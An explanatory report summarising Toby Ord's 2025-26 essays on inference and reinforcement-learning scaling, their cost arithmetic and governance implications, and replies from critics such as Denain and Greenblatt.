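# Toby Ord on inference scaling: the 2025 analyses and what they imply for AI governance

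## Background: how computing power is spent on AI, and what Ord wrote

Inference scaling means getting better results from an AI system by devoting more computing power to each use. Until about 2024, AI companies improved their systems mostly by using more computing power to train them before release. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote a series of essays about the shift from scaling training to scaling inference. They discuss what the shift costs, how far it can go, and how it affects laws and forecasts that assume training runs will keep growing.

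Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University and an affiliate of Forethought, a research organisation. According to his author page there, he has also advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations. Outside AI, he is best known for *The Precipice* (2020), a book about catastrophes that could destroy humanity's future.

### Three stages of spending

Compute means computing work, which engineers count in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). A company that builds and sells a language model uses compute at three stages.

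A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model some text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights to make the right prediction slightly more likely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Ord gave the example of a model predicting the fifth word from the first four. Trillions of such predictions produce a "base model", which contains a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained in how to behave.

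In post-training, the next stage, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Since 2024 they have put growing amounts of compute into one form of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and the developer adjusts the weights according to whether it succeeded. Much of what the model learns is how to write a useful chain of thought, the working it produces before its answer.

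The company then deploys the model for people to use. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. A model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the size of a short word. Each token takes about the same amount of compute, so a model that writes ten times as much reasoning before it answers costs about ten times as much to run.

Ord compares spending computing power on AI to a company trying to get better work from an employee. Pretraining is like paying for school, then a degree, then perhaps graduate study. Inference scaling is like giving the employee more time on the job without further education, such as 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a client report instead of ten. By default, a language model writes the report in one go. With more inference, it can draft, criticise and reorganise the report before handing over only the final version. Ord links this difference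 to psychologists' distinction between quick intuition (System 1) and slow, methodical thought (System 2). Reinforcement learning fits the comparison less neatly. It resembles practice on marked exercises, which partly teaches the employee how to use the extra time well.

### One-off and recurring costs

A company pays for training once, however many people go on to use the model. It pays for inference again with every answer. In the appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord puts this into a formula for all the compute a system uses over its life, leaving out constant factors:

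total compute ≈ (N × D) + P + (d × N × I)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, P is the compute for post-training, d is the number of answers the model gives, and I is the number of tokens it writes per answer. For a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Ord takes N as 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 10^3. Pretraining then uses about 10^25 operations, and a single answer uses about 10^15.

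If the pretraining compute is spread across ten billion answers, each answer's share is 10^15 operations, as much as its own inference takes. Across a hundred billion answers, the share falls to 10^14, but each answer still takes 10^15 operations of inference. If the company has the model think ten times as long, inference rises to 10^16 operations per answer, however many customers it has. Ord wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that costs of this kind "can't be made up in volume".

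The two kinds of cost overlap a little. The standard way to use ten times as much training compute is to use about three times as much data and three times as many parameters, and the extra parameters also make every later answer about three times as expensive. The recurring cost matters little to someone with a single question, because on Ord's numbers a model could write trillions of tokens in reply before the cost approached that of pretraining. It matters to companies with millions of users, and Ord reports that the leading commercial systems apparently already use more compute in deployment than in training.

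Companies can also run a model extensively in-house to generate training data for the next model. Ord calls this inference-during-training and distinguishes it from inference-at-deployment, which serves users' requests. Inference-during-training is a one-off cost, and much of his argument about governance depends on which of the two a company chooses.

### How to read the charts

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two make a factor of 100. In *The Scaling Paradox* (January 2025), Ord gives the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, an increase of nearly two orders of magnitude at each step. On an ordinary axis one metre long, with GPT-4 at the far end, GPT-3 would be 1.5 centimetres from zero and GPT-2 0.2 millimetres. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000, so the three models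 are almost evenly spaced.

The familiar chart of Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has a logarithmic vertical axis, so its straight line represents exponential growth and can make that growth look modest. When the logarithmic axis is instead the horizontal one, showing compute, a straight line means that each equal gain takes several times more compute than the one before. If 10 units of compute buy a score of 40% and 100 units buy 50%, extending the line gives 1,000 units for 60%. Statisticians call the two types log-linear and linear-log. Because these names are easy to confuse, Ord proposed "log-x chart" for the second type in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025).

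The score on such a chart is usually the share of problems a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Ord's essays repeatedly refer to AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students that is a qualifier for the country's Mathematical Olympiad. No score can pass 100%, so a straight line on a benchmark chart must eventually level off. The full curve looks like a stretched S, with the straight part in the middle.

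The research organisation METR uses a different measure for agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), called the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled human would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%.

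### The reported slowdown in pretraining

Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that the compute used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Many people expected this growth to continue. Late in 2024, several publications reported that OpenAI's next model had disappointed the company. In Ord's account to 80,000 Hours, the model had used ten times the compute of GPT-4, yet the improvement was hard to see and it did worse on quite a few things. Similar reports followed about other leading developers. The sources were unnamed employees, who described gains too modest to justify the expense.

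Ord suggests that the explanation is a shortage of good text. He points to court documents about Meta's Llama 3 model, whose developers turned to LibGen, a pirate library of copyrighted books, because they could not match GPT-4 without it. The indexed web still held about thirty times as much text as a model of that size uses, so on this account the developers were short of good text more than of text overall.

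The significance of the reports is less clear. They came from anonymous sources, and a disappointing return on ten times the compute does not show that the scaling laws had failed. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, so a tenfold increase was only half a step on a logarithmic scale. Ord allows that the scaling laws may still have held, with companies lacking the data to exploit them. He found OpenAI's next steps more persuasive. It released the model in 2025 as GPT-4.5 with little ceremony, said that it was not a frontier model, and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord finds it remarkable that a company would treat the successor to GPT-4 this way. He also grants that the slowdown is hard to measure and that "not everyone agrees".

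### What OpenAI showed with o1

Shortly before those reports, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. *OpenAI o1 Results*, a commentary from ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known set of puzzles for testing AI, says o1 was new in using chains of thought both in training, through reinforcement learning, and when answering a question. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, says that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

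Two charts illustrated the claim by plotting o1's accuracy on AIME, one against "train-time compute" and the other against "test-time compute", meaning inference. On both, the points climbed in a fairly straight line. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had left the numbers off them.

Without the numbers, an outsider cannot tell how much compute or money any point on either line represents, but the shapes of the lines are still informative. Ord reads each axis as covering almost exactly two orders of magnitude, and the inference line as twice as steep as the other. He later used this comparison to estimate how poorly reinforcement learning scales. It is also unclear what "train-time compute" includes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* considers the same ambiguity in an OpenAI chart of o1's training and concludes that the axis must count only the compute for reasoning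 training. If it counted everything, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 on top of pretraining that was far from finished, which makes little sense.

By the end of 2024, there were reports that the old method was reaching its limits, and two new ones had been publicly demonstrated. Many people in the field speculated that companies would shift from scaling up pretraining to scaling up inference. Ord's essays start from that speculation.

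### The essays in order

Ord published the essays on his own website, and this report uses his dates. Several also exist as preprints, and Oxford's repository lists one of them, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), as not peer reviewed.

- 13 January 2025, *The Scaling Paradox*: AI has improved fast over time, but the scaling laws that companies took as encouragement imply very poor returns on each extra unit of compute.
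- 21 January 2025, *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart*: the charts for o1 and its successor o3 make steeply rising costs look like steady progress.
- 12 February 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*: a shift to inference would upset the assumptions behind much AI policy, including legal thresholds that rest on training compute. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) issued a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, as a technical report in October 2025. Some of its claims are milder: where Ord had first written that inference scaling would lower the importance of open-weight models, those anyone can download and run, he now wrote that it would "somewhat lower" it.
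- 7 May 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*: METR's data fit a model in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task.
- 19 September 2025, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*: per hour of training, a model can learn between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.
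- 3 October 2025, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*: most of what reasoning models gained on three benchmarks came from longer chains of thought.
- 20 October 2025, *How Well Does RL Scale?*: reinforcement learning needs far larger increases in compute than inference does for the same improvement, and the cheap increases are nearly over.
- 22 December 2025, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*: agents manage longer tasks each year, but the cost per hour of human work they replace may be rising too.
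- 4 February 2026, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*: after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord gives up the constant risk of May 2025. The risk of failure falls as a task proceeds, so agents do better on long tasks than he had estimated and worse on short ones.

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, collected the first eight as *The Scaling Series* and opened a thread for Ord to answer readers. In his next piece on AI, *Broad Timelines* (19 March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away, and about a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years.

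## Ord's case: each gain costs many times more, and the cost recurs

Ord's argument starts with pretraining. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how a model's error falls as developers give it more compute, data and parameters. The error fell smoothly over many orders of magnitude. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the paper who now heads Anthropic, have both said that these laws led them to build ever larger models. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord does not dispute the measurements, but he argues that they are evidence of very poor, though very predictable, scaling.

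### A million times the compute for half the error

The error is the test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. The 2020 charts hide the diminishing returns because both axes are logarithmic and the plotting software clipped and rescaled each one to fit the data. The loss therefore falls in a straight line from one corner of the frame to the other, as it would for any power law (where one quantity varies as a fixed power of another). Along the axes, compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 in the paper's units, a factor of a million, while the loss falls only from 6 to 3.

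The chart also carries the fitted formula, in which the exponent is 0.050:

loss = k × compute^(−0.05)

If a developer multiplies its compute by m, it divides the loss by m^0.05. Halving the loss therefore requires m^0.05 = 2, or m = 2^20 = 1,048,576. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have halved the error once, using a million times the compute, and that a second halving would take another millionfold increase, after which "probably it's game over".

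Ord also restates the formula in terms of accuracy, which he defines as 1 divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Under the paper's separate formulas for data and parameters, the amounts required grow as the 11th and 13th powers, so doubling the accuracy takes about 2,000 times the data and 8,000 times the parameters.

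Each generation of GPT models used about 70 times the compute of the one before. By the same formula, that should have cut the loss by roughly a fifth, since 70^0.05 is about 1.24. Users did notice the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But Ord argues that in any other field people would expect to notice a difference after spending 70 times as much, and would take a continuing need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing to scale.

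By a rough convention, computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, and intractable if they grow exponentially. A 20th power technically counts as tractable, but the convention works because the powers that come up in practice are rarely higher than 3. A later and more careful study from 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model trained for it, found slightly worse scaling. Its curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line even when both axes are logarithmic, so the compute needed grows faster than a power law would predict.

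In Ord's view, better algorithms lower the whole compute curve by a constant factor each year but do not change the 20th power. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year and that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. Together these make "effective compute" grow twelvefold a year. At that rate a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, which is why progress has looked so good over time despite looking so bad per unit of compute.

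Ord thinks Sutskever and Amodei still had a sensible reason to be impressed. Early models cost so little that a large company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any previous experiment, and the result might be a system that could replace more than half of all human labour. Revenue might also grow much faster than technical quality. If it grows more than in proportion to spending, each company has a reason to invest everything it can, and only a handful can keep up. At some level of quality, the systems might even start finding algorithmic improvements themselves.

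OpenAI has since offered two graphs as evidence on revenue, which show its compute and its revenue both tripling each year. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord doubted that the compute was producing the revenue. If it were, revenue would have to be almost exactly proportional to compute, and to have stayed so while OpenAI moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

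The argument's weak point is that it measures progress by test loss, a measure of prediction error. A loss that falls by a fifth may go with a small practical improvement or a very large one. Ord grants in *The Scaling Paradox* that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures. He has also argued that prediction error can fall without any practical benefit. In comments under his essay on reinforcement learning, he imagines a model that trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling as the rhymes accumulated, in line with the scaling laws, but it would become no more useful. He suspects something similar happened after GPT-4, whose training data already included much of the best text that exists. The million-to-one figure is therefore solid for prediction error, but it doesn't measure how useful each reduction in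 error is.

### What a straight line on a log-x chart costs

Pretraining at least follows something close to a power law. The log-x charts for reasoning models imply exponential costs. A straight line on such a chart has the equation

score = a + b × log10(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. Solving for compute gives 10^((score − a)/b), and the score now sits in the exponent. Suppose that 100 times the inference takes a model from 20% to 80%, which Ord describes as typical. Then b is 30. Ten more percentage points always multiply the compute by about 2.15, whether the model is climbing from 20% to 30% or from 70% to 80%, and six such steps multiply it by 100.

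Brute force, which means trying the simplest approach again and again until it succeeds, can be expected to have exponential costs. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, then ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand make success nearly certain. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, these points trace an S-curve, though the model is no better at the thousandth attempt than at the first. Problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, which stretches the curve and straightens its middle.

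Brown and colleagues ran this experiment with real models in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They had language models attempt the problems in several benchmarks tens, hundreds or thousands of times and kept the best solution. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* sets their results beside OpenAI's chart for o1. The brute-force curves are also close to straight between about 20% and 80%, so the straightness of o1's line is not enough to show that o1 does anything cleverer than repeated guessing. Ord guesses that it does, since OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to develop it otherwise. He complains that OpenAI published too little for outsiders to see how much better it is.

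A higher plateau or a steeper slope would impress Ord more than a curve shifted to the left. A model whose curve lies to the left of the old one's reaches the same scores with less compute, but the saving is a constant factor, like the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. A higher plateau could come from a method that levels off at 80% on a benchmark where earlier methods levelled off at 40%. His example of a steeper slope comes from programs that play games like chess by searching through possible moves. The standard search method, minimax, needs exponentially more compute as it looks further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning halves the exponent by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The compute needed still grows exponentially, but the line on a log-x chart is twice as steep.

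When METR researchers gave people and language models the same machine-learning research tasks and varied the time allowed, the human performance curve rose much more steeply than any model's. Ord wants companies to publish charts of this type, with a human curve, a brute-force curve, and results for old and new models at overlapping levels of compute. The launch chart for o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles had no such overlap, because every o3 result used far more compute than the o1 results beside it. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for those puzzles.

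ARC Prize's public leaderboard later made like-for-like comparison possible, and Ord concluded from it that the slope usually stays the same from one model to the next. By his own standard, this means inference has become cheaper but does not yet scale better.

### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

The o1 charts show that both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise scores, but not how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from training, which the developer pays for once, and how much comes from longer reasoning, which it pays for with every answer. Many people credit the training, because reasoning models beat their base models on mathematics and science even with extended thinking switched off. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord worked out the split for one pair of models.

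He needed a reasoning model and the base model its developer had started from, so he used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Using data from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, he plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a log scale. The results for 3.7 Sonnet at its various thinking settings lay along a fairly straight line, and the single point for 3.5 Sonnet lay a little below it.

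The vertical distance from that point up to the line is what reinforcement learning adds when the two models write the same amount, which Ord calls the RL boost. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line, towards longer chains of thought. On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems for high-school students, the RL boost was 6 percentage points. Chains of thought up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, so longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the total gain. Ord repeated the exercise on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME contest.

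| Benchmark | Points from RL at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92% is the least certain of the three figures, because the true curve flattens near the bottom of the range, where the base model's score lies. When Ord fitted S-shaped curves as a check, the RL boost was larger than with a straight line but still much smaller than the contribution of longer reasoning.

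In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had analysed the same pair of Claude models and credited each source with about half of the gain. They measured a different quantity, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score, using a family of models trained with varying amounts of compute. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model, and divided that by the compute the base model had used. For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond the result was about 9, meaning that reasoning raised the score about as much as using nine times the pretraining compute would have. Across models and benchmarks their central estimate was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. To divide the credit, they compared 3.7 Sonnet's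 gain with thinking switched off to its gain with thinking switched on, and found that roughly half the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, remained with thinking off.

Some of the disagreement comes from the units, since percentage points and multiples of compute are not interchangeable. Most of the rest comes from what it means for extended thinking to be "switched off". Even without it, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg noted this as a source of uncertainty, and their method counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a benefit of training. Ord's figures allow a rough estimate of that benefit. On MATH level 5, a 30-fold increase in length adds 28 points, or almost 6 points per doubling. A chain of thought two to three times as long would therefore add 6 to 9 points, at least as much as the whole RL boost. If those points were counted as gains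 from training, the training share would rise from 18% to between 35% and 45%, which is not far from half. Ord's method is better for his question because it compares the models at equal length, and the extra tokens cost money whether or not extended thinking is on.

Both analyses assume that 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for 3.7, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Ho and Berg found this plausible because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, but they acknowledged that their inference was speculative. If Anthropic improved the base model before it began the reasoning training, some of the 6, 9 and 4 points would come from those improvements. Reinforcement learning's share would then be even smaller, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion.

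A more basic problem with dividing the credit is that the longer chains of thought are useful because reinforcement learning taught the model to use them, so the 28 points depend on both the training and the tokens. Ord says the training "unlocked" the longer reasoning. His percentages are best read as the share of the improvement that disappears if the company doesn't pay for longer answers. They do not show that reinforcement learning mattered little. They also describe the first step from a base model to a reasoning model, at one company, in early 2025. Ord wanted to know what a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would do to the line, but he thought outsiders could not find out by comparing released models, because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning.

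### Ten thousand times the reinforcement learning

Seventeen days later Ord published an estimate anyway, by comparing the score gains on OpenAI's two o1 charts. On the inference chart, 100 times the compute raises o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. Sonnet 3.7 makes similar gains on another version of AIME, as do several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. On the training chart, 100 times the RL compute raises the score only from about 33% to 66%.

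He reads the second slope as almost exactly half the first. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two orders of magnitude more inference (a factor of 100), so it takes four orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, or RL (a factor of 10,000). In general, the RL multiple is the square of the inference multiple, so 3 times the inference gives about the same gain as 10 times the RL.

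The rounded numbers give about 4,000 times the compute, not exactly 10,000, because a model that gains 33 points per hundredfold increase would gain 60 points after 3.6 orders of magnitude. OpenAI's launch video for o3 covers a longer range, with three orders of magnitude of RL for o1 and one more for o3. Over that 10,000-fold range, the score on another version of AIME rose 62 points, from about 26% to 88%. This is very close to Ord's rule and is his best support for it. However, the data come from one company and one type of mathematics contest, and some readers have objected to treating such curves as a stable law.

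His other checks are less independent than they look. He notes that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its score, as the rule predicts if o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-engineering problems. But OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. The gap fits the rule if GPT-5 received ten times as much as o3, and Ord has no separate evidence that it did. Comparisons between released models also include the effects of the unrelated improvements he had warned about earlier in the month. If those improvements account for part of the threefold gap, reinforcement learning contributed even less than the rule implies.

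From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that inference has to grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. Reinforcement learning (RL) takes twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as inference for the same gain, so a jump of one GPT generation through RL alone would take about 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

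Ord calls this an educated guess. It is the product of two rough ratios, and small differences in either have a large effect on it. Using the slope from the rounded o1 figures lowers the estimate from a million to about 300,000. The practical conclusion hardly changes, because no company can multiply its whole training budget by either number.

In the discussion thread in February 2026, Ord used the estimate to work out how a company should divide its compute. If a gain of one GPT generation takes 100 times more compute for pretraining, 1,000 times more for inference or 1,000,000 times more for reinforcement learning (RL), then a tenfold increase in each is worth a half, a third and a sixth of a generation. When returns are logarithmic, the best split is proportional to those values, so Ord suggests 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference as an example. He expects the pretraining share to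 fall as companies run out of good text. Until then, the ratio implies that a company using as much compute for RL as for pretraining is using too much for RL.

### Why the early increases were nearly free

Ord attributes the rapid progress from reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025, despite how badly it scales, to companies starting with almost none of it. Pretraining a leading model took around 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning at first added a tiny fraction of that, so a company could use ten times as much reinforcement learning compute without changing its total cost much.

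In his illustration, RL brings total training compute to 1.01 times the pretraining compute for o1, and to 1.1 times for o3. RL compute rises tenfold, while the total rises by about 9%. In exchange, the company gets a gain that would otherwise require three times as many reasoning tokens in every answer, and so three times the deployment cost. For a company serving hundreds of millions of answers, this is a very good deal. The table extends this arithmetic, counting pretraining as 1.

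| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row brings the same improvement as the row above it. Until RL compute roughly equals pretraining compute, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds relatively little to total training compute. From there, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten.

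xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have reached that point in July 2025, when it launched Grok 4 and presented a chart with equal-looking bars for pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). The chart had no numbers, so it is weak evidence of the exact ratio. xAI had trained the model on 200,000 specialised chips in its Colossus data centre. Ord calculates that to achieve a GPT-sized jump through RL, xAI would have to replace every one of those chips with five data centres as large as Colossus, and then use five years of the whole world's electricity. He estimates that by October 2025 the industry had already increased RL compute by something like a million times while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

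Epoch AI's work on reasoning models supports a similar expectation with a different argument. If RL compute continued to grow tenfold every few months, as it did between o1 and o3, Epoch AI expected it to catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year. This argument is based only on the observation that a small part of a budget cannot grow faster than the whole for long, so it does not depend on the slope of any benchmark curve.

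Whether the first step past parity is worth its cost depends on how much a company spends on deployment. At parity, training has cost 2 units, and the next tenfold increase in RL adds 9 more. Having the model write three times as many tokens instead adds twice the existing deployment cost. On these figures, more RL is cheaper for any company that will spend more than 4.5 units on deployment over the model's life, a little over twice its training spend so far. The next tenfold increase adds 90 units, so deployment would have to cost 45 units to justify it. The price of further gains therefore starts to rise steeply at parity, but scaling can continue, and the most widely used models can go somewhat further than the rest.

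Ord's estimate of the remaining room for RL scaling has grown a little. In October 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from parity, and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap RL scaling. In the February 2026 thread he still counted about a factor of ten before parity, but he added another factor of ten beyond it because OpenAI had shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. He therefore expected only a modest slowdown in 2026 and a clearer one from 2027. He also warned that some of the slowdown might not show up in benchmarks. Reinforcement learning works on tasks that have computer-checkable answers and that companies care enough about to train on, so scores on those tasks have become a poorer guide to everything else the models do.

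Once RL becomes expensive, the remaining source of gains is inference. In the abstract of *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* Ord concludes that most further gains from the reasoning approach will require companies to increase the number of reasoning tokens, and therefore their deployment costs, by orders of magnitude. For the first reasoning models, reaching the best scores added about 1% to the cost of training and multiplied the cost of an answer by around 30. If every customer wanted those scores, a company that had been spending one unit on training and one on deployment would see its total spending rise from 2 units to about 31.

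The inference line may not stay straight either. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and beyond that it has to continue from a summary of its earlier reasoning. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord guessed that the curves bend to a slightly lower slope at that point, and noted that the published curves end before it.

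## The critics' case: high costs are temporary, or reflect bigger tasks

Ord expects companies to get most of their further gains from inference, and so to pay for them again with every answer. In February 2026, while he was discussing his essays with readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, two researchers published replies. Neither disputes that the best results are expensive when they first appear. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argues that they don't stay expensive for long. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs have risen mostly because models now take on bigger tasks. A further objection, which would hold even if both were wrong, is that some answers are worth a great deal and need to be found only once.

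### The price of a fixed ability

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain accepts much of Ord's account. He agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, the extra thinking often takes less compute than extra reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lets a model do tasks that its predecessor could not have done with any amount of inference, but he agrees that most of these need longer outputs, which the user pays for each time. He even suspects that Ord understates the returns on inference, because Ord's estimates mostly leave out the gains from repeated attempts.

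He disagrees with Ord about how long the burden lasts. Ord's study of agents' costs covered models that were the best available when they were released, so it could not show how much less a later model would cost to do the same work.

The cost of an answer depends on the model's parameters, the number of tokens it writes and the price of computing. Denain expects all three to fall. Developers can reduce parameters through distillation, in which a large model writes out good reasoning and a smaller one is trained to imitate it. They can reduce tokens by training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at reasoning within a single step, without writing anything down, although Denain notes that this may require larger models, which would raise the cost per token. Engineers keep finding cheaper ways to run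 the same model, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. Each generation of chips also does more arithmetic per dollar.

Denain's worked example comes from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, on its high reasoning setting, used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27%. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 reached about the same score on its low setting with some 5 million tokens, between eight and nine times fewer. Denain puts the overall fall in cost at roughly threefold over eight months, which implies that a GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. The whole saving therefore came from shorter reasoning.

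A threefold fall every eight months is about fivefold a year. Denain estimates that the price of a given ability generally falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year, and MIT researchers found the same range in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Denain imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly does the job for $50,000. At the faster rate, the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it would be $2,000 after two years. Ord's figure for a gain of one GPT generation is 1,000 times the inference. If prices kept falling at these rates, they would offset that increase in three years at the faster rate and a little over four at the slower.

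Denain doubts that costs will keep falling at this rate. There is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to real work. He also warns against relying on Epoch AI's own earlier figures for inference prices, which don't account for reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions leak into training data.

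Ord had heard a version of this argument a year before, when he wrote about the cost of o3's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles and many people told him that the price would soon drop. In an April 2025 thread, he reported that it had instead gone up tenfold, but the increase was in ARC Prize's estimate of the cost of the original run, which rose from $20 to $200 per task on o3's cheaper setting. The revision is a good reason to distrust early cost estimates, but it is not evidence about how quickly later models match o3 for less.

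Falling prices matter more to customers who want a particular job done and can wait than to those who need the newest ability now, because by the time last year's results are cheap, the best models can do more at a higher price. Distillation also requires a developer to have already built and run the expensive model that the small one imitates. In a discussion thread with Tremlett and readers, Ord predicted that growing inference would limit both how many people companies could serve and how many could afford the service, and that some developers would go back to getting more out of pretraining. Denain's trend shortens the time that these limits on access apply to each ability, but it doesn't remove them at the frontier.

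### Bigger tasks, or more spending on the same task

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, agrees with Ord that a company can raise the cost of each use only so far before the AI stops being worth using, but disagrees about what should count as inference scaling. A model's bill may go up because it is doing a larger task, which a person would also have charged more to do, or because it spends more on compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Greenblatt counts only the second kind of increase as inference scaling.

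Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour and an agent does one-hour tasks for $5 each. If its successor does eight-hour tasks for $40 each, a task costs eight times as much but still only 5% of the human cost, so cost would not prevent another improvement of the same kind. If each eight-hour task instead costs $400, the agent's cost has risen from 5% of the human cost to 50%, and one more doubling of that share would eliminate its cost advantage.

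Greenblatt makes the point with a chart that plots time horizon against task budget, both on logarithmic scales. Human workers form a straight diagonal line, since twice the money buys twice the hours. Each AI has a curve, called a Pareto frontier, showing the longest task it can manage at each budget when run as well as possible. The curve starts out roughly parallel to the human line, then flattens as extra compute helps less and less. A more capable AI's curve is a little further to the left and stays straight for longer.

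He then redraws the chart with the budget as a fraction of human cost. The straight part of the curve becomes almost vertical, because the AI costs about the same fraction for short tasks as for long ones, and the flattening part trails off to the right. When a new model extends the vertical part upwards, users get longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost, and the improvement could be repeated, but if the model reaches longer tasks only by spending a larger fraction, the gain is one-time.

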